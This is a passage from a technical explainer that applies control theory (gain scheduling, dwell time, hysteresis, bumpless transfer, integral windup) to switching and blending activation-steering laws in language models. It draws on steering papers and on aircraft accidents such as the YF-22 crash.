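Under A1, each deviation halves at every token, but each unit of excess formality also adds two units of hedging. If both deviations start at 1, hedging rises to 2.5, then falls to 2.25, 1.63 and 1.06. It dies away because formality keeps halving and soon adds almost nothing to hedging. A2 works the same way, with formality and hedging swapped.

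The average of A1 and A2 is [[0.5, 1], [1, 0.5]]. With this matrix, formality raises hedging and hedging raises formality, so if both deviations start at 1, they grow to 1.5 after one token, 2.25 after two and about 58 after ten. An eigenvalue is a factor by which a matrix multiplies some pattern of deviations at every step, and a loop is stable only if all its eigenvalues are smaller than 1 in size. The eigenvalues of A1 and A2 are all 0.5, but their average has an eigenvalue of 1.5.

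With a weight w on A1 and 1 − w on A2, the blend has eigenvalues of 0.5 ± 2√(w(1 − w)), so it is stable only if one law has more than about 93% of the weight. The usual remedy, adding a design point, fixes this. If the designer finds a third law for the middle that removes the coupling, with the step matrix [[0.5, 0], [0, 0.5]], every blend of it with A1 or A2 has eigenvalues of 0.5 and is stable.

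The failure needs at least two quantities that affect each other. With only one quantity, the average of two stable multipliers is always stable. The coupling must also be strong: if the 2s in the matrices were 0.8, the average would have an eigenvalue of 0.9 and would be stable. The example shows that the failure can happen, but we can't use it to estimate how often, because nobody has a reliable step matrix for hedging and formality.

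Chang and Rasmussen give an example with a very simple plant, whose deviations die away without any control. Each of their two controllers keeps the plant stable, but one is unstable when disconnected, so its output stays bounded only because the feedback loop corrects it. Blending the two outputs weakens that correction. The system becomes unstable once the other controller has 25% of the weight, and it stays unstable until that controller has all of it. A steering law that adds up past errors has a similar weakness, because its sum keeps growing when its weight is too small to correct the error.

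A blend can also be stable but perform badly. *Gain Scheduling of Observer-Based Controllers with Integral Action* (Trangbæk, Stoustrup and Bendtsen, 2006) simulates a pump and a valve keeping a tank's level constant. One controller relied on the valve for fast corrections, and the other used the valve less to save energy. Mixing their gains gave a stable loop at every weight, but with 96% of the weight on the energy-saving controller, the level would have oscillated badly. A test halfway between the two controllers could easily have missed this problem.

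### Interpolation with a stability guarantee

Stilwell and Rugh (1999), in *Interpolation of observer state feedback controllers for gain scheduling*, proposed a method that keeps the loop stable at every interpolated point, and they illustrated it with a missile autopilot. Puyou and Berard give the formula for the feedback gains. For two controllers with gain matrices K1 and K2, it is

K = (w₁K1W1 + w₂K2W2)(w₁W1 + w₂W2)⁻¹,

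where w₁ and w₂ are the weights. W1 and W2 describe ellipses of deviations. Each controller must shrink its own ellipse, which means that any deviation inside the ellipse stays inside it. If W1 and W2 are equal, the formula reduces to ordinary linear interpolation.

The same construction stabilises the hedging example, provided that a change in the gains changes the step matrix by the same amount. A1 shrinks an ellipse that extends to 4 in hedging and 1 in formality, so W1 can have 16 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. W2 has 1 and 16. Halfway between the two laws, the formula gives

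(A1W1 + A2W2)(W1 + W2)⁻¹ = [[0.5, 0.12], [0.12, 0.5]],

whose largest eigenvalue is 0.62 instead of 1.5. The ellipse for A1 allows only small deviations in formality, so the formula gives A1's response to formality a weight of 1/17 instead of 1/2.

The guarantee holds only if the range of conditions that one controller can stabilise overlaps with its neighbour's range, and if the formula blends the two only inside that overlap. Puyou and Berard tried to meet this requirement for a flexible airliner, using nine controllers for three speeds and three frequencies of wing bending. Each controller already kept the aircraft stable at the neighbouring design points. But the method also required the aircraft model inside each controller to change with the flight condition, and they could not meet the overlap requirement with controllers in that form.

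They therefore kept the internal model fixed, interpolated linearly and checked stability afterwards. Just four of the nine design points were enough to stabilise the aircraft over the whole range. A single check of that range was too pessimistic to confirm this, so they divided the range into four zones and confirmed stability in each.

Wu and Kim note that even where Stilwell and Rugh's condition holds, the guarantee covers only constant parameters, not ones that change quickly. Chang and Rasmussen, as well as Trangbæk's group, avoid some of these limits by rewriting each controller as a common base controller plus a correction. They choose a form in which any stable correction leaves the loop stable, so they can safely average the corrections. The resulting controller contains a model of the plant.

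For steering, A-LQR's Jacobians could supply such a model for the layer loop, but no comparable model exists for the token loop. Designers of most steering laws can only use simple interpolation and check the result, as Puyou and Berard did.

### What changing weights add

Interpolation causes a further problem when the weights depend on the system they control. Suppose a steering law blends two edits u₁ and u₂ according to a signal ρ:

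u = (1 − w(ρ)) u₁ + w(ρ) u₂.

If the activation changes slightly, u₁ and u₂ may change, and so may the weights. The total change is

δu = (1 − w) δu₁ + w δu₂ + (u₂ − u₁) w′(ρ) δρ.

The first two terms are the blend of local behaviours the designer intended. The last is a cross-term that neither law contains. It equals the difference between the two edits, multiplied by the rate at which the weight changes with the signal and by the change in the signal.

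For example, two laws might add the same vector with strengths 2 and 6. If the weight goes evenly from 0 to 1 as the signal rises by 4, the strength changes by 1 per unit of signal. If the weight does so over half a unit of signal, the strength changes by 8 per unit. The slope of a single gate has the same effect. But if the two laws add different vectors, the cross-term acts along the difference between the edits, a direction the designer may never have tested.

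A wider transition between steering laws shrinks the cross-term because the weights change less steeply, but it also puts more text under a blend that nobody designed instead of a single tested law. Leith and Leithead conclude that designing local controllers and then blending them is justified only if there is little blending or if the system changes slowly enough for the cross-terms not to matter. Setting the weights from an external signal avoids the problem within a reply.

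Local models also measure deviations from different operating points. Leith and Leithead warn that leaving out the resulting constant terms can make a blended controller unstable.

### Controllers that agree only at the design points

Two programs can implement the same controllers at every design point and still behave differently between them. Suppose the medical law uses a gain of 0.2 and a setpoint of 4, while the role-play law uses a gain of 0.8 and a setpoint of 10. If z is the reading, the two edits are 0.2(4 − z) and 0.8(10 − z). Halfway between the contexts, averaging the edits gives

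0.5(8.8 − z),

while averaging the gains and setpoints separately gives

0.5(7 − z).

Both programs use a gain of 0.5, but one holds the reading near 8.8 and the other near 7. When two laws have different gains, averaging their edits gives a setpoint closer to that of the law with the higher gain.

Leith and Leithead explain in *Appropriate Realisation of MIMO Gain-Scheduled Controllers* that infinitely many nonlinear controllers match a given family of linear ones at every design point. Some follow the linear designs over a wide region around each point, and others only over a tiny one. In their wind-turbine work, a poor choice of implementation cancelled the benefit of scheduling. The best implementations were linear in everything except the scheduling variable, and they performed substantially better than others, including some that matched the linear designs at every equilibrium.

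An implementation can fail even at the design points. *A Velocity Algorithm for the Implementation of Gain-scheduled Controllers* (Kaminer, Pascoal and colleagues, 1995) uses the example of an underwater vehicle whose drag grows with the square of its speed y. Near a speed y₀, drag already provides damping of 2y₀, so the local controller adds β − 2y₀ to make the total β at every speed. The obvious implementation replaces y₀ with the measured speed and applies the force −(β − 2y)y, along with a term that adds up past errors. But the gain now changes with y and multiplies the whole speed instead of a small deviation from y₀, so the true damping is only β − 2y₀. With β = 4, the loop loses all its damping at a speed of 2 and is unstable above it, although the linear design is stable at every speed.

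The remedy is the velocity form. The controller first calculates how fast its output should change, using the current gains, and then adds up these changes. For the vehicle, the rate of change of the force is

(r − y) − (β − 2y)ẏ,

where r is the wanted speed and ẏ is the rate at which the speed changes. At a steady speed ẏ is zero, so a small change in the gain has nothing to multiply, and the damping is β again. Kaminer and colleagues prove that this restores the linear designs at every equilibrium for a fairly general class of controllers. They leave open how far from equilibrium the result stays stable.

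A steering law with a setpoint could use a similar form at each token:

c(t) = c(t−1) + k[e(t) − e(t−1)] + m e(t).

Here c is the steering strength, e is the error, and k and m are gains that depend on the context. Suppose the error stays at 2 while the context changes k from 1 to 3. A law that sets c = ke would raise the strength from 2 to 6 at once. With m = 0.1, the velocity form raises it from 2 to 2.2 and then keeps changing it only while an error remains.

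This has drawbacks for text. If m is too small, the steering strength set during a medical discussion persists long after the conversation moves on. Readings also jump from token to token, and the middle term responds to every jump. Steering by adding a constant vector doesn't measure an error, so it has no useful velocity form.

The linearisation far from equilibrium in Leith and Leithead's survey blends local models of the plant, the system being controlled. The blended model keeps a direct relation to the local ones, but building it requires explicit equations, which are not available for a conversation.

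### Blending vectors, strengths, setpoints or probabilities

Averaging the steering vectors of two contexts weakens the edit if the vectors point in different directions. The average of two vectors of length 1 at an angle γ has length cos(γ/2). This is 0.97 at 30 degrees, 0.87 at 60, 0.71 at 90 and 0.5 at 120. For the English and Swahili versions of the Assistant Axis, whose cosine similarity is 0.378, the average would have length 0.83. A schedule that blends vectors therefore steers most weakly midway between the two contexts, where the context is least certain.

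Rescaling the average to length 1 restores the size of the edit but not its full effect on both readings. When the two vectors are at 90 degrees, the plain average moves the reading along each vector by 50% as much as that vector alone would, and the rescaled average moves it by 71% as much. Moving both readings by the full amount requires adding the vectors, which gives an edit 1.41 times as long as either one. The right choice depends on whether mixed text needs both behaviours in full or something in between.

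A designer can also rotate from one vector to the other. With a weight w on the second vector, the combination

[sin((1 − w)γ) v₁ + sin(wγ) v₂] / sin γ

has length 1 throughout and turns at an even rate. If the vectors point in nearly opposite directions, small errors in them can change the route completely.

The same geometry is a reason to consider curved paths for the activations themselves. If typical activations in two contexts have length 10 and are at right angles, the point halfway along the straight line between them has length 7.1, which is shorter than usual for either context. Later layers normalise their input but add their output to the unnormalised sum, so their additions would be larger than usual relative to the activation. A curved path could keep the length at 10. However, ordinary text may never produce the activations along that path, even if their length is typical,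 so a designer would have to compare the text the model generates when steered along each path.

Blending strengths is simpler because the direction stays the same. The dose-response test covers every intermediate strength, but an intermediate strength may still be wrong for mixed text. In the invented model B, the halfway point between 2.0 for medical questions and 3.75 for role-play is about 2.9, which is too weak for role-play. A medical question inside a role-play has its own acceptable range, which may not lie between the other two.

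Blending only the setpoints helps stability when the contexts share a vector and a gain. While the blending weight stays constant, the loop responds to deviations in the same way at every setpoint, at least in a linear model. If the vectors differ, their readings are on different scales, and the average of two setpoints may have no clear meaning.

Averaging output probabilities avoids mixing activations. The software runs the model once under each law, averages the two sets of next-token probabilities and samples from the result. The simplified model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues shows how averaging probabilities differs from averaging steering strengths. The table uses the earlier example of "dull", "pleasant" and "ecstatic".

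| Method | "dull" | "pleasant" | "ecstatic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength 0 | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| Strength 3 | 0.5% | 17% | 83% |
| Average of those probabilities | 45% | 12% | 43% |
| Strength 1.5 | 21% | 37% | 42% |

Averaging the two laws' probabilities mostly produces one of the two extremes, while steering at an intermediate strength makes the moderate word much more likely. Averaging also needs two forward passes and two caches for each token. Because both runs continue from the same sampled text, each law is applied to text containing words that the other law made likely.

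A shared vector with a blended strength or setpoint seems the best starting point for most contexts. It leaves the fewest combinations untested, and the designer can add a separate vector for any context where the shared one fails.

### Steering several attributes at once

Researchers usually combine steering directions to produce several behaviours at once, which is a different task from moving between contexts. Their experiments still show whether edits that work alone also work together. In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) steered sentiment, topic and style in four diffusion language models. These models start from corrupted text and refine all positions over many steps, rather than writing one token after another.

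Zhou and colleagues edited features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each activation as a combination of a few active features. They chose 20 features for each attribute, with little overlap between attributes, and added the edits together. They also tested difference-in-means vectors. For each method, they tried strengths from 1 to 20 and chose the one that gave the most control over the text within limits on its quality. They waived the perplexity limit for the difference-in-means vectors on MDLM and SEDD. The table gives a classifier's average confidence, in percent, that the text had the intended attributes.

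| Model | Features, one attribute | Features, two or three | Vectors, one attribute | Vectors, two or three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM | 89.5 | 75.8 | 69.9 | 77.3 |
| SEDD | 97.7 | 89.7 | 97.1 | 92.2 |
| LLaDA | 95.0 | 84.1 | 52.8 | 48.1 |
| DREAM | 99.5 | 95.3 | 95.5 | 84.7 |

Combining attributes reduced control by 4 to 14 points with feature steering. Combining ordinary steering vectors also reduced control on three models. Control did not fall on MDLM, but perplexity rose from 46 to over 300, so that result doesn't support adding vectors. On DREAM, feature steering also reduced fluency, from 3.75 out of 5 for unsteered text to 2.05 for single attributes and 1.69 for combinations.

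Edits also changed attributes they were not meant to change. On MDLM, this interference reached 57 percentage points when the steering strength was constant over all refinement steps, but only 33 when Zhou and colleagues concentrated each edit on the steps where its attribute normally forms. On that model, half of the topic signal appears within the first 2% of the steps, and half of the sentiment signal within the first 23%. Including more of the lower-ranked features for an attribute would have made interference worse, since these increasingly carried other attributes too.

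To balance the attributes, the researchers also measured the lowest strength at which each one reached a chosen level of control, then scaled the edits in proportion. If topic needs a strength of 4 and sentiment needs 12, for example, topic gets a third of the common strength. With constant steering, this raised average control by 6.4 points on MDLM, 1.1 on SEDD and 1.5 on DREAM, but lowered it by 6.7 on LLaDA. Measuring attributes individually is therefore a useful starting point for combining them, but it doesn't reliably predict the best balance.

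These results may not carry over to models that write one token at a time, because a diffusion model can revise the whole text after an edit, while these models keep each token once it is sampled. Steering several attributes at once also does not test what happens when the steering weights change during a reply.

### Whether vectors from different contexts are comparable

All the ways of blending vectors assume that a difference between two vectors reflects a difference in what the contexts need. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a reason to doubt this. For small edits, the change in the model's output scores is approximately Jv, where v is the steering vector and J is the Jacobian from the steered layer to the output. If some direction v₀ satisfies Jv₀ = 0, then

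J(v + v₀) = Jv,

so v and v + v₀ have the same effect. Output alone can't reveal which of them the model "really" uses, and the steering vector is then called non-identifiable.

Venkatesh and Kurapath built vectors for five traits, such as formality and truthfulness, in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. They added random perpendicular directions to each vector and scored the models' text with classifiers. The average difference in scores was 0.12 standard deviations on Llama and 0.13 on Qwen, below their 0.2 threshold for a negligible difference. But in a separate test on prompts like those used to build the vectors, the difference was about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness, which they attribute to noisy classifiers.

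Outputs with similar classifier scores were not necessarily the same. Adding a direction as long as the steering vector changed the next-token scores by 54% to 105% as much as the steering vector did. Replacing the vector with a random one of equal length changed the scores more, a result Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise, but geometry alone predicts a difference. Two random vectors of equal length are about 1.41 times that length apart, so the change from adding a direction should be about 0.71 times the change from replacing the vector. The measured ratios were 0.67 to 0.73 on Qwen and 0.47 to 0.68 on Llama, so there may be some effect beyond geometry on Llama.

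They also compared difference-in-means vectors with vectors along the direction of greatest variation in the activations. The cosine similarities between the two kinds of vector ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the classifier scores differed by at most about 0.25 standard deviations. This comparison is hard to interpret, because two vectors that both had little effect would also give similar scores.

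The experiments therefore support only the conclusion that vectors with quite different directions can get similar scores for a trait. This is still a problem for blending, because J depends on the prompt. Suppose the medical vector is v + a and the role-play vector is v + b, where a has no effect in medical text and b has none in role-play. Their average, v + (a + b)/2, adds half of b in medical text, where nobody has tested it. The blend can therefore change something unrelated to the trait even if both vectors pass their own tests.

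Setpoints have the same problem even if the vectors have identical effects on the output. The projection on v + a differs from the projection on v by a · h. If a · h is usually 3, a setpoint of 10 for v corresponds to 13 for v + a, and this difference is unrelated to the behaviour that the context needs.

A designer can reduce the problem by computing one vector from examples of all the contexts and varying only its strength or setpoint. Separate vectors are worth having only if each works clearly better in its own context than the shared vector. The designer has to measure this on the generated text, because vectors with low cosine similarity can still have similar effects. For example, Yoo and colleagues found that each language's own axis worked only slightly better than the English one.

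## Switching between contexts without jumps or oscillation

A designer can avoid untested blends by applying one steering law at a time and switching when the context changes, so that every edit comes from a tested law. However, badly timed switches can make a system unstable even if each law is stable on its own, and some of a law's effects remain in a language model after the software turns the law off.

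### How alternating between stable laws can fail

The hedging and formality example from the previous section also fails under switching. Under the step matrix A1, excess formality adds to hedging, and under A2, hedging adds to formality. Both laws are stable when used alone.

Suppose the software alternates between A1 and A2 at every token, and both deviations start at 1. At the first token, A1 raises hedging to 2.5 and halves formality to 0.5. At the second, A2 transfers hedging into formality, which rises to 5.25. After four tokens formality is about 23.6, and in the long run the deviations grow by a factor of about 2.1 per token. They grow because each switch reverses the direction of the transfer before they can fade.

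Keeping each law in use for longer gives the deviations time to fade.

| Tokens under each law | Change over one full cycle | Average change per token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | × 4.5 | × 2.12 |
| 2 | × 4.1 | × 1.43 |
| 3 | × 2.3 | × 1.15 |
| 4 | × 1.008 | × 1.001 |
| 5 | × 0.39 | × 0.91 |

When each law is used for four tokens at a time, the deviations still grow slightly. With five or more, the overall deviation (the square root of the sum of the two squared deviations) falls to at most 63% of its previous size over each period, even if the periods differ in length.

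### Dwell time

Engineers call the minimum time between switches the dwell time. In *Supervisory control of families of linear set-point controllers Part I. Exact matching*, Morse (1996) designed a "supervisor" that chooses which of several controllers to connect to a plant. Later work credits that paper with the general result that a finite family of stable linear systems stays stable under any sequence of switches if the dwell time is long enough.

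Hespanha and Morse (1999), in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, relaxed this condition to allow occasional quick switches. They require the number of switches N in any interval of length T to satisfy

N ≤ N₀ + T/τ.

Here τ is the average dwell time, and N₀, the chatter bound, allows short bursts of switching. They proved that if all the systems in such a family are stable, there is a finite τ that keeps the switched system stable, whatever the value of N₀.

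The idea behind the proof is to measure deviations differently under each controller. In the example, let the size of the deviations under A1 be

√((hedging / 9)² + formality²),

and swap hedging and formality in the formula under A2. At every token, the law in use shrinks its own measure to at most 62.4% of its previous value. A switch replaces one measure with the other, which can multiply the size by at most 9. After T tokens and N switches, the size is therefore at most

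9^N × 0.624^T

times its starting value. If there is one switch per five tokens on average, this limit falls by about 3% per token, so an average dwell time of five tokens is enough. Four is too short, as the table shows.

The chatter bound still matters for text. Three extra switches in a burst raise the limit by a factor of 9³, or 729. The true growth would be much smaller, but the deviations could still ruin a paragraph before they die away. Also, a dwell time that guarantees stability as a strict minimum does not always guarantee it as an average. *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* gives a counterexample.

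Hespanha, Liberzon and Morse (2003) explain in *Hysteresis-based switching algorithms for supervisory control of uncertain systems* that with a strict dwell time, the controller in use may perform unacceptably before the next switch is allowed. If the plant is nonlinear, its state may even grow to infinity in that time. In a steered model, a role-play law with a dwell time of 50 tokens would stay in use until those tokens had passed, even if a fictional doctor started giving real dosage advice.

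The software can reduce this risk by switching to the safer law immediately and applying the minimum dwell time only before it switches back. With two laws, every cycle then includes a full period under the safer law. If that period is at least ten tokens, the average dwell time is at least five.

These results cover switching alone. In *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, Eslami and Yu (2026) analyse AI agents that change their own controllers while running. They argue that the standard stability conditions for adaptation and for switching are not sufficient when the two occur together and decisions arrive late. A steering law that switches on a smoothed signal combines switching with delay, so its designer should allow more time between switches than an analysis of switching alone suggests.

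### Chattering and hysteresis

A dwell time sets a minimum time between switches. Hysteresis uses different thresholds for switching on and switching off, so after one switch the signal must move at least the distance between them to cause another.

The token loop used earlier to study gates shows the effect. Let e be the probe's reading minus the threshold z₀, and let the gate set the strength to either 0 or 8. The next deviation is then

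0.8e + 2 with the gate off, and 0.8e − 2 with the gate on.

With a single threshold at zero, the loop settles into a cycle. A reading 1.1 above the threshold turns the gate on. This pushes the next reading to 1.1 below the threshold, which turns the gate off again. Engineers call this rapid switching chattering.

With hysteresis, the gate turns on only when e rises above an upper threshold and off only when e falls below a lower one. A wider gap between the thresholds makes the switches less frequent but the swings in e larger.

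| Thresholds for e | Tokens between switches | Swing either side of z₀ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 only | 1 | 1.1 |
| +3 and −3 | 3 | 3.2 |
| +4.5 and −4.5 | 5 | 5.1 |
| +6 and −6 | 7 | 6.5 |

Hysteresis can't end this oscillation, because the reading cannot settle between the thresholds. It moves toward a value 10 above z₀ when the gate is off and 10 below z₀ when the gate is on. To settle, the loop needs a steering strength between off and fully on, which a gate that changes more gradually can provide.

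Hysteresis works much better against noise. Suppose steering doesn't affect the signal, which fluctuates by up to 1 on either side of z₀. A single threshold causes a switch at every crossing, whereas thresholds at +3 and −3 cause none.

To find out why a gate is chattering, a designer can hold the steering strength constant and record the signal. If the signal still keeps crossing the threshold, the cause is noise or a real change in the text, and hysteresis should help. If the crossings stop, the steering was causing them.

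With several contexts, overlapping regions serve the same purpose as two thresholds. *Gain Scheduling using Time-varying Kalman Filter for a class of LPV Systems* (Cha, Rotkowitz and Anderson, 2008) divides the range of the scheduling variable into overlapping regions, each with its own design. The controller keeps its current design until the variable leaves that design's region, even if the variable has already entered another. A steering schedule could likewise keep the medical or role-play law until the estimated probability of that context falls below 30%.

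Another form of hysteresis compares the candidates' recent performance. In the method that Hespanha and Morse analyse, each candidate model of the plant predicts the output, and the supervisor keeps a running sum of each model's squared errors, with older errors gradually counting for less. The supervisor switches to the candidate with the smallest sum only when the current candidate's sum is at least 1 + h times as large. A small constant keeps every sum above zero, because otherwise tiny differences between two near-perfect candidates could cause chattering.

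For m candidates, their formula gives an average dwell time of

half-life of the sum × log₂(1 + h) / m.

With two contexts, a half-life of 20 tokens and h = 1, this is 10 tokens. The result assumes that one candidate model is correct throughout. But in a conversation, the correct candidate changes with the context, and each change can add further switches.

### Matching the edit at the moment of the switch

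Even a single switch can cause a jump if the new controller's first edit is very different from the old controller's last. Bumpless transfer avoids this by setting up the new controller so that these two outputs are equal. Bernhardsson and Åström list bumpless parameter changes among the issues a gain-scheduling designer should consider.

For a controller that adds up past errors, this means choosing the starting value of the sum. Suppose a steering law sets the strength to

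c = 0.5e + S,

where e is now the setpoint minus the reading, and S grows by 0.1e at every token. If the previous law ended with a strength of 6 and the error is 2, starting with S = 0 would drop the strength to 1. Starting with S = 5 keeps it at 6, and the new law then adjusts it gradually. The velocity form from the previous section does this automatically, because it stores the last strength and adds changes to it.

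Most steering laws have no such sum to set. A designer can instead add a correction that fades:

edit = new law's edit + rⁿ × (old law's last edit − new law's first edit),

where n is the number of tokens since the switch and r is between 0 and 1. This also works if the two laws use different vectors, although the model then receives an untested blend while the correction fades.

In text generation, an immediate jump in steering strength is safer than a smooth change when the old strength is harmful in the new context. For example, the invented model B needs a strength of 2.0 for medical questions and 3.75 for role-play. With r = 0.8, a smooth switch from medical questions to role-play takes nine tokens to reach 3.5, the lowest acceptable strength for role-play. In the other direction, the strength takes three tokens to fall to 3.0, the highest acceptable strength for medical questions.

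A new controller may be unable to recover a plant that the old one has left in a bad state. The National Research Council's *Varieties of Aircraft-Pilot Coupling Experience* (1997) describes the 1994 accident of a China Airlines Airbus at Nagoya. The autopilot was set to climb away from the runway and pushed the nose up with the stabiliser, an adjustable surface on the tail, while the crew were trying to land and pushed the nose down with the elevators. By the time the pilot disconnected the autopilot and tried to climb, the stabiliser setting was so extreme that the nose rose to 52.6 degrees. The aircraft slowed to 78 knots and stalled, and the pilot could not regain control.

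### The YF-22 accident

Bumpless transfer matches the two controllers' outputs at the moment of the switch, but the new controller may still respond much more strongly to the next error than the old one. Such a change in response triggered the crash of a YF-22 prototype fighter on 25 April 1992.

The pilot made one low pass over the runway at Edwards Air Force Base without trouble. On the second pass, he turned on the afterburners and raised the landing gear. Raising the gear automatically changed how strongly the aircraft responded to the control stick. The nose began to swing up and down at an altitude of about 40 feet, and after four or five oscillations the aircraft hit the runway. The pilot got out safely, but the aircraft was destroyed.

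The National Research Council reports that nothing on the aircraft had malfunctioned and identifies the unexpected change in stick response as the basic trigger. The control laws with thrust vectoring (moving the engine nozzles to help turn the aircraft) were meant for high altitude, and nobody had designed or analysed them for low, slow flight. Test procedures required thrust vectoring to be off at low altitude, but the test team had left it on. Small stick movements then commanded the tail surfaces to move almost as fast as they could. The surfaces lagged behind the pilot's commands, and this delay also contributed to the oscillation.

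The pilot was part of the feedback loop and was still responding in a way that suited the old stick setting. According to the National Research Council, a pilot controlling an aircraft very tightly typically leaves a gain margin of about 1.5, so a 50% increase in gain, from either the pilot or the aircraft, is enough to keep oscillations from dying away.

The accident resembles a steering schedule that switches on one condition, such as the end of a role-play, without checking other conditions that affect the new law. It involved only one switch, so it does not illustrate the instability caused by alternating between A1 and A2. The designer should compare the gains of the old and new laws as well as their first edits, and test the new law in every combination of conditions where the switch can occur.

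The National Research Council's *Aviation Safety and Pilot Control* (1997) found that almost every aircraft with electronic flight controls had at least one unwanted interaction between pilot and aircraft during development. It lists switching between control modes as one of the changes that can set off an oscillation.

### Integral windup

Integral windup occurs when a controller keeps adding up errors while its output is at a limit. When the error changes sign, the controller first has to undo the excess.

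Suppose the earlier steering law, c = 0.5e + S, has a maximum strength of 8 to protect coherence, and a user's instructions keep the error at 5 for 40 tokens. The sum S reaches 20, although the strength is capped at 8. Then the topic changes, the text overshoots the setpoint and the error becomes −2. The law should reduce the strength at once, but S falls by only 0.2 per token. If the error stays at −2, the law keeps steering at full strength for another 55 tokens.

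The usual remedy is to stop adding to the sum while the output is at its limit and the error would push it further. In the example, S then stops at 5.5, and the strength drops to 4.5 as soon as the error changes. Resetting or matching the sum when the context changes also helps, since errors from a role-play are of little use in setting the strength for a medical answer.

Windup is mainly a risk for steering laws that add up errors from token to token. PID Steering computes its sum over layers in advance, so the sum can't grow during a conversation.

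An accumulating sum can also be useful. *Closing the Loop* applies PID control to a model that generates music, using features from a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder keeps only the strongest features at each step and sets the others to zero, so a small edit has no effect. The integral term adds up the error until the edit is large enough to be kept. Compared with constant steering, this gave smoother transitions in pitch and note length, and output about 5% closer to real music on a standard distance measure. The designer still has to limit the sum, because it grows while the edit has no effect.

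A Boeing 777 test flight in 1994 had a related problem. After touchdown, the speedbrakes pitched the nose down, and the pilot's corrections set off an oscillation. The National Research Council reports that tests pointed to the controller's integrator, which adds up its input over time, as a main cause. There was a delay when the pilot reversed a large movement of the control column. Such a delay is typical of windup, although the council does not use that term for this event. Engineers changed how the controller managed the integrator to remove the delay. They also reduced the integrator's gain from 8 to 3 at touchdown, which is a form of gain scheduling.

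### Why steering continues after the software turns it off

When an autopilot disconnects, the aircraft keeps its current speed and attitude, but later control movements can correct them. The effects of steering a language model last longer after steering stops, because the cached keys and values of steered tokens remain, along with the words generated under steering.

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, tested how long the effect of steering lasts after the steering stops. Their method, Prefix Steering, steers one or a few tokens, starting at the last token of the prompt. In tests on four models and five tasks, steering even one token often kept much of the behavioural effect of steering the whole reply, with less damage to general abilities. The method also worked when the behaviour was the format of a final answer that came after a stretch of reasoning, long after steering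 had ended.

Zhu and Zhu explain this by comparing steering with adding a token to the prompt. A new prompt token adds one more key and value to the weighted average that an attention head computes. Steering edits an existing token, which changes both how much attention it gets and what it contributes. They prove that, under a mild condition, some edit to one existing token produces exactly the same head output as adding the new token.

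The edit that achieves this match depends on the current token's query, but the same edit works for a large set of other queries. If queries have 128 dimensions, a query can change freely in at least 126 of them without breaking the match. For queries outside this set, the error is at most proportional to their distance from it. This explains how a brief edit can act like an instruction that remains in the prompt. However, the proof covers only one head in one layer and holds the rest of the context fixed, so it does not show that steering and prompting are equivalent in a whole model.

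Prefix Steering changes both the cache and the text, so its results can't separate the effects of the two changes. Belitsky and colleagues' one-time cache edit is evidence that cached vectors alone can steer a model. *Knowledge Packs (2026)* also steers with a single cache edit but changes only the values. It argues that adding vectors to keys is destructive because the model rotates each key to encode its token's position. However, Belitsky and colleagues' gains on some tasks suggest that key edits are not always harmful.

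Because of this persistence, the simple token loop underestimates how long steering's effects last after it is switched off. In that loop, a deviation shrinks by 20% at every token, so only about 1% is left after 20 tokens. Attention has no such fixed decay rate. Suppose a model has written 200 steered tokens and attends equally to every token of its reply. After another 20 tokens without steering, the steered tokens still get 91% of that attention. Their share falls to half after 200 unsteered tokens and to 10% after 1,800. Real attention is uneven, so the effect may fade faster or slower, but a dwell time based on the simple loop could be far too short.

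Opening a gate by mistake, even briefly, may also do disproportionate harm. If one steered token can shape a whole reply, steering 5% of the tokens could have much more than 5% of the effect of steering all of them. The designer can reduce this risk by requiring several high readings in a row before the gate opens.

The software can remove the edits from the cache by running the existing text through the model again without steering and storing the new keys and values. This takes one extra pass, and the text still contains the words that steering produced. Steering in the opposite direction may cancel some of the remaining effect, but it also adds new edits to the cache and can overshoot.

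### Going back and regenerating

Steering can also start too late, leaving the tokens written before the gate opened unsteered. *Steering When Necessary* (Cheng, Gan and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by deleting recent tokens and regenerating them.

After each token, their method uses probes on selected attention heads to estimate the probability p that the answer has departed from the wanted behaviour. If p exceeds a threshold, the method deletes the last ten tokens and generates them again with steering. Steering then continues for the rest of the answer. Its strength is αp, where α is a constant, so it rises with p.

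They tested the method with Llama 2 7B Chat on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. The open-ended score again combines truthfulness with informativeness. The multiple-choice score is the percentage of questions on which the model selects the correct answer.

| Method | Open-ended score | Multiple-choice score |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 66.50 | 33.41 |
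| Full method | 80.56 | 48.71 |
| Full method without going back | 62.11 | 35.01 |
| Decision based on the question alone | 72.55 | 41.86 |
| Fixed strength, only after a detected problem | 82.08 | 42.96 |
| Fixed strength on every answer | 76.11 | 38.31 |

Going back made the largest difference. Without it, the open-ended score was lower than with no steering. Cheng and colleagues conclude that steering after a problem appears comes too late, but this would explain only why steering didn't help, not why it made answers worse. The sudden change in the middle of an answer probably did harm too, for example by making the rest less informative. The published scores don't separate truthfulness from informativeness for this variant, so they can't confirm this.

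Adapting the strength to p, rather than fixing it, raised the multiple-choice score by almost 6 points but lowered the open-ended score by 1.5. Most of the open-ended improvement therefore came from when and where the method steered.

Deleting a token removes it from the text and removes its keys and values from the cache, so it can no longer affect later tokens. Software could switch between steering laws in the same way. When the gate detects that a role-play has turned into a medical question, the software could go back to the start of the current sentence and regenerate it under the medical law. Earlier tokens would still carry the role-play law's edits unless the software also recomputed the cache.

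Each time the method goes back, it generates only ten extra tokens. But the software has to buffer at least ten tokens before showing them to the user, since it can't take back words the user has already read. If the new text keeps triggering the probes, the software could delete and rewrite the same passage indefinitely. A limit on the number of attempts prevents this, but the designer has to decide what the model should do when it reaches that limit.

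## What can be proved about stability

A stability proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, including untested changes of context, while testing a steering law on sample conversations shows only that it worked on those conversations. Control engineers have such proofs for gain-scheduled systems, and researchers have proved three similar results for steering. Every proof needs a mathematical model of the system being controlled, and the steering proofs use models much simpler than a real conversation.

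### Why stability at every constant setting is not enough

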